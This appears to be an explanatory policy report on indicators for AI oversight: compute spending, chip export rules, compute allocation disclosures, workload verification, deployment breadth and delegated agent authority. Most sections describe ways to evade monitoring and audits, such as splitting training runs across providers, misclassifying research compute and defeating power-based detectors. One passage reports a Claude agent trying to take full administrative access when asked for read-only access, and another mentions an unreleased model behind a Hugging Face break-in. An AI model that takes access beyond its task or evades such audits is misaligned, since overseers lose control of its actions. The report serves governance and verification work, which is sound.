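Large technology companies report their capital spending every quarter and usually forecast it for the year. In early 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Money spent on chips can add computing power within months, while money spent on land and buildings may take two years or more. The totals combine both kinds of spending and include other projects, such as robots and satellites in Amazon's case.

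A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending of its own, so an analyst needs its contracts instead. These can show how much capacity the developer expects and when it will arrive. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) noted a week later that the filing did not yet include Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Strauss and O'Reilly argue that American securities rules require their inclusion. Anthropic also did not disclose how much it paid each company.

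Power connections can give the earliest warning. Utilities file some large-customer agreements with state regulators, and grid operators publish demand forecasts. A large new connection often takes two to five years, especially if it needs new lines or power plants. But a developer can shorten that warning by generating its own power. In 2024 xAI set up its first large site in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, using an existing factory and gas turbines. Connection requests also overstate future demand, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project.

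Data centre construction is harder to hide and usually takes one to three years. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from permits and satellite images, using the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips will draw. In late 2025 it expected five American sites to reach about one gigawatt each during 2026. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

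An analyst can estimate an upper limit on a site's training compute from its power supply. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a limit based on the H100 will be too low for a site that uses them.

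Chip sales come latest and are closest to actual computing power. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about 93%, or roughly $108 billion, came from data centres. If customers paid an average of $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, including networking equipment, Nvidia sold 2.2 to 2.7 million chips in the quarter. Customs records can show the destination country. Export licence applications name the buyer and the intended use, but in the United States they are confidential, so only officials can use them.

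| Indicator | Main sources | Rough time before the capacity is in use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power connections | Utility filings, grid forecasts | 2 to 5 years | Whether anyone will build the site |
| Construction | Permits, satellite images | 1 to 3 years | Which chips it will hold and who will use them |
| Capital spending | Company accounts and forecasts | A few months to 2 years | How much goes on AI chips |
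| Chip deliveries | Sales, customs and licence records | Weeks to several months | What the chips will run |

These indicators give the longest lead time but the least detail, because construction is slow and has to come first. A company that applies for a grid connection in 2026 may not have decided which model it will train in 2029, or whether it will use the site mainly to serve customers. A large new site therefore justifies expanding testing capacity, but it is weak evidence of any particular danger.

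Chip counts are more informative about countries than about models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if that estimate were off by a third, the US would still have a large lead. Such estimates are much less reliable when chip makers design products around the rules that determine which chips officials count.

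### The A800 and H800

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it sold them a similarly modified version of the newer H100, called the H800.

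| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, gigabytes per second | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed until April 2025 |

Slower links hinder large training runs because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips spend less time waiting for one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, all of which an official who tracked only restricted chips would have missed. By the design formula, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

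The 2023 revision dropped the condition on link speed, so the A800 and H800 became restricted. It also added a limit on processing score per unit of chip area, to stop sellers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other affected markets had recently accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue.

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 was just under the new rule's lower limit of 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to running models, if not to training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The first workaround lasted about a year and the second about eighteen months. The new limits did not affect chips customers already had.

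Nvidia followed the rule as written, but the effect was still gaming in the sense used for the other indicators, because exports of restricted chips fell while Chinese developers kept buying most of the same capability. The 2022 rule was easy to satisfy because a chip that missed either condition was exempt. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had the same form. According to Ansari, it required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second.

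An indicator can avoid this problem by adding up the processing power of all AI chips sold, including those below a legal limit. It doesn't need a limit because, unlike export rules, it isn't used to decide which sales to stop.

### Rented chips and scattered sites

A count of chips by country also misses chips that companies rent abroad. Chinese developers, for example, have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

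The amounts rented may be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. This is only rough evidence, because companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm a rule does them. Renting could still change a national comparison considerably. If Chinese companies rented capacity in third countries equal to half of what China has at home, a nine-to-one American advantage would be six to one in practice.

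Enforcing the rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud providers would check a customer's identity and owners, count its chip-hours and raise a warning when its usage reached set fractions of a compute threshold. They would not need to see the customer's code or data. But a customer could avoid triggering a warning by splitting a run among several providers so that each handled only a small share.

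Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They examined ways to split or modify a workload to avoid regulation, and derived a detection method that relies on what cloud providers could realistically observe. Software can already recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests involved cooperative users, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

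Developers also have ordinary reasons to train across many sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, gives the example of a company that needs ten gigawatts and finds it easier to get two gigawatts in each of five places. Training this way is difficult because the sites have to keep billions of changing parameters synchronised over long distances.

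Spreading chips across more sites could hide them from satellites and power meters. Sixty thousand H100s in one place draw about 84 megawatts, which is easy to detect. If they were divided among a hundred buildings, each building would draw less than one megawatt and would not stand out among ordinary commercial premises. Sales records would still give the total number of chips, so an inspector could compare the chips a company has bought with the chips it can show, and ask where the rest are.

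MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers how the United States and China could find secret training spread across several sites under an agreement to stop training. Either country could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. The operator could disguise the traffic between sites, but evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI concludes that the paper's methods together make a secret operation highly unlikely to succeed. That conclusion assumes an agreement with inspection rights, which no government has today.

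### Compute allocation disclosures

Even a perfect count of a company's chips doesn't show how the company uses them. A million chips pose a different risk when they are used to find better training methods than when they are used to serve customers. Research use matters more as a warning because better methods can advance the frontier without a larger training run, as happened with the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

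The AI Futures Project's proposal for compute allocation disclosures would reveal this division. Dean and Larsen describe five steps.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type and number of chips, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research also record the code and data. Entries for customer use record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed back into training.
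2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours.
3. It sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute was idle.
4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
5. An independent auditor checks the result.

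The most important category is capabilities research, which covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running existing models to support that work. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after it deliberately slows down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
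| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The combined share of the first two rows falls from 66% to 20%. For a company with a million H100-class chips, that would move 460,000 of them away from making models more capable.

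The published shares depend on the rate used to convert one type of chip into another. Suppose a company uses 100,000 new chips for research and 300,000 H100s for customers. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 40% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 50%. The right rate varies with the job, so a company could choose the rate that gives the share it prefers without recording anything false. An auditor should apply the same rates to every company and keep them fixed from one report to the next.

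The share of compute used for an activity can also fall while the amount rises. A company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute, but had 3.3 times as many chips, would use as much compute for it as before. Companies should therefore publish their total compute in H100-hours alongside the percentages.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any rule to slow AI development, even one that does not mention compute, requires verifying how companies divide their compute. For example, a company could promise to delay using its newest model internally and then run it on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors therefore have to establish that the declared split is accurate and that the company has no undeclared compute.

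Lifland also argues against delaying large training runs while research continues, because researchers would keep finding better methods and the first run after the delay could use all of them at once. Disclosing research compute could give early warning of such a jump, while data on training compute would give none until someone planned the run.

### How a company could misreport

Dean and Larsen worry most about research run on outside compute and about capabilities work that a company puts in the wrong category. Both can happen without anyone lying. A team that wants to finish its experiments may describe them in whatever way avoids a limit, and managers may not ask questions. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company is not running research on outside compute or miscategorizing capabilities work. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that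 the leadership does not know about.

A company might get outside compute by renting chips through a partner, or by using a rival's model for its own research, so that the work appears in the rival's logs. Lifland adds that a developer's public model could do AI research for an apparent customer who passes the results back, which the log would show as customer use. Some customers pay for a service in which the developer keeps no transcripts, so the auditor could not read what the model had done for them.

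The boundary between categories is unclear, which makes it even easier to misclassify work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, but it would also make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen count such mixed work as capabilities research. They think the exact definition matters little as long as no other internal category can produce large gains in capability.

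The AI Futures Project suggested a different solution in August 2026. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to outside customers and another, for example 25%, to safety work done in public. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results from the second share, with few exceptions. They would not have to judge whether each project advanced capabilities, because a company would have little reason to develop a commercial advantage in public. The drawback is that some safety work, such as studying how to defeat safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

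Penalties would help deter deliberate misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as their financial reports. If investors can sue over a figure, the chief executive who signs it has good reason to make sure it is right.

### What a 6% error could hide

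Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies want to evade it. They estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%, but this is a forecast for a proposed system and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

How much compute a company could hide depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the compute of a company with a million H100-class chips, the company could hide 60,000 chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. If it is a share of only the 20% that the company reports as capabilities research, the company could hide 12,000 chips, and the same run would take about eight months. In either case, the company could train a model at the American compute threshold within a year without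 the auditor noticing.

This calculation assumes that the hidden chips can work together on one run. If the error instead consists of thousands of small jobs recorded in the wrong category, on chips scattered through the company, that compute would be much less useful for training a large model. It could still support many small experiments, which researchers often use to develop new methods.

The proposal aims, more modestly, to slow capabilities research as a whole. A company that reported 20% but used 26% would be doing 30% more of this research than it admitted, but still 60% less than at the original 66%. Dean and Larsen estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. An undetected 6 percentage points above that limit would shorten the delay. They do not expect the delay to be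 enough on its own, and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

So a disclosure with a 6% error could support a company's claim to have cut capabilities research by more than half, but not a claim that it wasn't training a particular model. The error would also be too large for the limits suggested in August. Minimum shares of 70% and 25% leave only 5% of compute for private research, so a hidden 6% would more than double it.

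### Checking the declared work from outside

Some false entries would show up in a site's electricity use. In the example, 7% of compute is idle, slightly more than the 6% error. If a company reported 60,000 busy H100s as idle, those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts more than idle chips would, and an auditor with access to the site's meters could notice. Reporting capabilities research as safety research would leave power use almost unchanged.

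Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a finer measurement by clipping a sensor around a chip's power supply and recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. A detection program learned only what permitted work looked like, in this case idling and running a model, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

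The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would give an inspector about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, the inspector could wait to respond until many connected chips triggered alarms together.

A more serious weakness is that the program learns from a recording of permitted work, and the operator could secretly train a model during that recording. The program can then learn to treat training as normal. It may miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have no sign of the problem. The inspector should therefore choose the jobs for the recording and watch them run.

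The method also separates training from inference, rather than capabilities research from other work. A chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning would probably draw a current much like that of a chip serving customers. An auditor would still need the company's logs to find out who requested the output and where it went.

Power readings for whole sites are less well tested. Ansari found no published study of how often they misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training. Counters built into the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to get into enough data centres. In a non-specialist's overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to use. A treaty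 to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off.

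## Measuring how widely AI is deployed

Measures of deployment breadth show how many copies of a model are running and who depends on them, while a chip count only indicates how many could run.

How widely a model is deployed helps predict how far a failure would spread, because all copies of a model share the same parameters and an input that makes one misbehave will probably work on the others. It is a poor guide to when a failure will begin, since the same fault can exist in a model with ten users or ten million. Wide use can also make a model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers about a day later. Those users already had a newer model to switch to, but a bank that had built its work around one model might not.

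| Part of breadth | What it helps to estimate | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people a failure reaches directly | People active in the past week |
| Organisations | How many institutions have to respond | Businesses using a named model |
| Running copies | How much faulty work could happen at once | Streams of text in progress at the peak |
| Sectors | Whether essential services could fail together | Use by industry |
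| Dependence | What stops if somebody switches the system off | Work halted in a trial shutdown |

These can differ widely. An engineer with 40 agents is one user with 40 running copies.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily. All three figures can be right, because the first counts businesses and the other two count employees by how often they use AI.

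Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some measure the share of firms that use AI and others measure the share of workers employed by those firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% by the first measure and 56.2% by the second. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) applies both measures to the same Census survey, and the second gives a result nearly twice as high.

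How often people use AI also matters. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counted workers who use AI at least monthly. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, Nordqvist (2026) cites a tracker that also estimates hours of use.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
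| Employees using AI a few times a year or more | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers using AI monthly or more | Summer 2026 | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Employees using AI a few times a week or more | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Businesses using AI | December 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
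| Firms using AI, unweighted | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Employees using AI daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

Rewording a survey question can change measured AI use as much as a real change in use can. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The new wording would have set off an alarm with a 15% threshold. Asking each question of a separate random sample for a few months would show how much of such a jump comes from the wording.

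Trends within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports that in August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Over the next year, the first group grew by about 18% and the group of daily users by about 60%. Anyone who tracked only the total number of users would have missed most of the growth in regular use.

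The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives some notice of changes in how widely AI is used. In the latest figures, 28.2% expect to. TechInformed describes a comparison of past expectations with actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. More recently, actual use was 2.3 percentage points above the forecast.

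These headline figures cover AI in general, which is their main weakness as a warning about a particular model. If a quarter of businesses use AI and 60% of those rely on one model, a fault in it could directly affect 15% of all businesses. If ten models shared the market equally, a fault in one could directly affect 2.5%. Surveys should therefore ask which model a business uses, including the model inside any software it buys.

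### Developers' data and surveys of agents

Developers can measure use of each model from their own logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by July 2025. They sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, and more than 70% of the messages had nothing to do with paid work. Workplace surveys would miss most of this use. But outsiders cannot check the logs, and a person with several accounts may be counted more than once.

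Figures on agents are rougher, and neither source below gives the number of agents running. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in early 2026, examined 30 prominent agents and found that most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A fault in one family could therefore appear in products from many companies at once.

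### Estimating running copies from hardware

Here, a running copy is one stream of text that a model is generating at a given moment. A chip can work on many streams at once, so there can be many more copies than chips.

Running copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Suppose a company runs a model on 100,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, and each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second. The company can run two million copies at once, or 20 per chip.

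A rate of 1,000 tokens a second is plausible for the model in the earlier examples, which needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second would reach that rate at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is often lower when a model generates text, because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory. At 10%, the same chips could run only 500,000 copies. They could run several times as many copies of a model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token. An outsider who doesn't know the model's design can trust the result only to within a factor of ten.

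Token totals can be used to check estimates of how many copies are running. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its service for software developers was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. That is 100 million a second, the same as in the example, so it would also suggest two million copies. But OpenAI's total probably includes the text that its models read as well as the text they write, so the real number of copies was probably lower. AI developers should report the two kinds of tokens separately.

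The formula also leaves out agents waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply, since they generate nothing in the meantime. A developer could include them by reporting its peak number of open sessions.

### Measuring dependence

Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily mean dependence on it. An office where everyone drafts emails with AI could go back to writing them without it within the hour. A hospital that uses AI only to check prescriptions could be in serious trouble without it if the pharmacists who used to check them have left.

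The benefits of AI at work are already concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI, but their executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A national adoption rate would not show how much AI use and its benefits vary.

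Even a small share of computers can matter a great deal if critical services depend on them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

A trial shutdown is the most direct way to measure dependence. An organisation could switch off an AI system for a morning, under supervision, and record which tasks stop, how many staff can do them by hand and how long recovery takes. If recovery takes one hour in the first trial and six hours in a trial a year later, dependence has grown even if the number of users has not.

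Many organisations would plan to switch to another company's model. Switching can look easier in a trial at one organisation than it would be in an emergency, when thousands of customers might need the same spare capacity at once. Regulators could ask the other providers how much extra demand they could take within a day.

### Models at work inside their developer

A model may be in use inside the company for months before anyone outside gets access, and during that time its count of outside users is zero. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face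 break-in had no public users.

Counting employees would not fill this gap. If a developer with a million chips and 5,000 employees gave 1% of its chips to internal agents, the formula above would allow 200,000 running copies, or 40 per employee. Kwon and Casper (2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*) write that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and more access than the models customers use, so each internal copy may also pose more risk.

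The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively internally". About every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

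None of these provisions requires the developer to state how many copies it runs or when internal use began. The transparency report for a new model does not provide this information either, because it is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively" and gives the state no independent way to verify the summaries. The duties also apply only above the law's compute threshold, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

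New York's law has nearly the same provisions on internal use. It adds a register of large developers, so the state knows whom to ask, but the register does not list their internal models.

The EU's AI Act may cover internal deployment, but this is still unsettled. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it sometimes does, and Pistillo adds that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service for their own use in the Union. The main exception is for systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for this exception.

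The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for more specific information. Signatories must report to regulators how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. These reports would be a useful indicator of internal deployment if they came early enough, but Kwon and Casper note that they are due when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework.

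A more useful report would give the date of first internal use, the peak number of running copies, the number of tokens they generated and the teams that used them. The developer already needs most of these figures to manage its chips. An auditor could compare them with the compute allocation log, which should clearly show 10,000 chips running an unreleased model.

### Legal criteria based on reach

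Training compute is a poor indicator of how many people a model affects, so some laws also count users. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission considers this among several criteria when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, so reaching 10,000 users does not automatically lead to designation. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider measures of reach promising where the concern is harm from widespread use, but caution that developers of freely downloadable models may not know who uses them.

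Developers could exploit the word "registered". If one developer sells directly to 12,000 small shops and another sells to 50 software companies whose products serve 200,000 businesses, the first meets the presumption but the second may not, even though far more businesses rely on its model. Counting the businesses that the software companies serve would fix this, but the developer would have to get those numbers from the software companies.

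User counts also depend on how the product is defined. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. OpenAI reported about 41 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million in the six months to September. A slightly broader definition of a search could have put the service over the threshold half a year earlier, but that is not evidence that OpenAI chose the definition to avoid the extra duties.

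A developer could also exploit the definition of a release. California's law does not treat a model as deployed if outsiders have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore describe a pilot with thousands of customers as an evaluation and postpone its transparency report. To prevent this, a regulator could ask how many people outside the company have access for any purpose. The regulator should also make the final decision on which companies are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a policy may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

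### Whether wider use has come before more harm

Breadth would be a more valuable warning indicator if past increases had come before increases in harm, but the best-known figures don't show this. According to Allen's growth figures, about 5.7% of American businesses used AI in September 2024, up by roughly half from 3.7% a year earlier. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents worldwide in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

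The two rose together, so the comparison provides no evidence of lead time. It is also weak evidence that wider use caused more harm, because journalists were paying more attention to AI as well, and incident counts depend heavily on that attention. Bommasani and colleagues note that the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, relies mostly on press reports.

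Official records may eventually help. California will publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But one summary cannot show a trend, and the law's narrow definition excluded the Hugging Face break-in. Comparing industries would be a better test. If wide deployment gives early warning, industries that adopted a model sooner should also have seen incidents rise sooner, and the time from adoption to that rise would be the lead time. Analysts would need incident reports that record the industry, model and date. They would also need to know how much each industry uses the model, so that they could tell a higher failure rate from a larger number of users.

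## Measuring how much authority is handed to AI

Two companies that run the same number of copies of a model may face very different risks if one lets it draft payments and the other lets it send them. Access settings, bank limits and approval logs record much of this delegated authority outside the model.

### Six components to record

| Component | What to record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
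| Permissions and credentials | Systems the agent can read or change, and when its access expires | Further systems that one credential opens |
| Spending | Limits per payment and per day, and the amount spent | Costs outside the account, such as computing time |
| Reversibility | Share of actions that nobody can undo, and the cost of undoing the rest | Backups that fail when someone needs them |
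| Unattended time | Time between human inputs, especially the longest stretches | Faster systems do more in the same time |
| Human decisions | Share of actions that a person decided, refusals and review times | Whether the person understood the request |
| Power to stop | Who can stop the system, and how long it takes in a drill | Other agents that the system has already started |

A single limit can be misleading. An agent that may spend $200 per payment, with no daily limit, could spend $100,000 in 500 payments.

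Human approval and reversibility also need separate records. A manager can approve an email to 10,000 customers, but that does not make it possible to recall the email. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how a person and an agent share control, and "agency" for how far-reaching the agent's available actions are. Reversibility belongs to agency because it depends on the tool and on what reversing the action would require.

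### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and several recent frameworks adopt or adapt them. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches a risky step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

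*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead grades what an organisation allows an agent to do, from A1, where the agent acts only when someone calls it, to A5, where it holds operational authority within set policies. At A3 the agent carries out whole workflows, but people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse what it does. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay between A1 and A3.

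A single authority level for a whole system is too coarse a measure. A coding agent, for example, may run tests freely but need approval to change a live website. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, therefore sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of the work. Even then, two agents at the approver level can differ enormously in what they can reach, so an analyst should report the components alongside the level.

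A level also describes how somebody designed the system to work. The people who use it may work quite differently.

### Autonomy in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest field study of agents' autonomy so far. It covers sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

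In Claude Code, the median stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Tracking only the median would have missed this increase.

Among the tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant the AI more freedom, may also attempt harder work.

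A Claude model classified these calls, so part of the measurement came from an AI system. The model also had no access to reviews that customers carried out elsewhere, so the true share of calls with human involvement may be higher. The working-time figures come from timestamps and have neither problem.

An auditor who reads only an AI system's default settings can greatly underestimate the authority it has in practice. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts those allowing any command at 5%, and those with rules that are nearly as permissive at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

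An agent can also acquire more authority than its task requires. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it. Auditors should therefore compare the access an agent holds with the access it has used, and remove any it has not used.

### Reading an approval log

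Suppose an agent makes 1,000 approval requests in a month. The reviewer refuses 20, and the median review takes four seconds. The approval rate is 98%, close to the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code.

At least half of the reviews took four seconds or less. At about four words a second, a reviewer can read 16 words in that time, which is enough for a command that lists some files but not for a 50-line script. If many of the requests were long, the reviewer approved some of them without reading them.

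A median review time of four seconds can have innocent explanations. The requests may have been short and nearly all acceptable, perhaps because an automatic filter had already removed the bad ones. The reviewer may have been watching the agent and decided before the prompt appeared. The median also does not reflect how long the slow reviews took. It would still be four seconds if someone spent four seconds on each of 900 routine requests and ten minutes on each of the other 100.

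The 20 refusals don't settle the question, because the log doesn't show how many requests were bad. If every refusal was correct, the log would look the same whether the reviewer caught 90% of about 22 bad requests and let two through, or caught 13.6% of about 147 and let 127 through.

The lower rate comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

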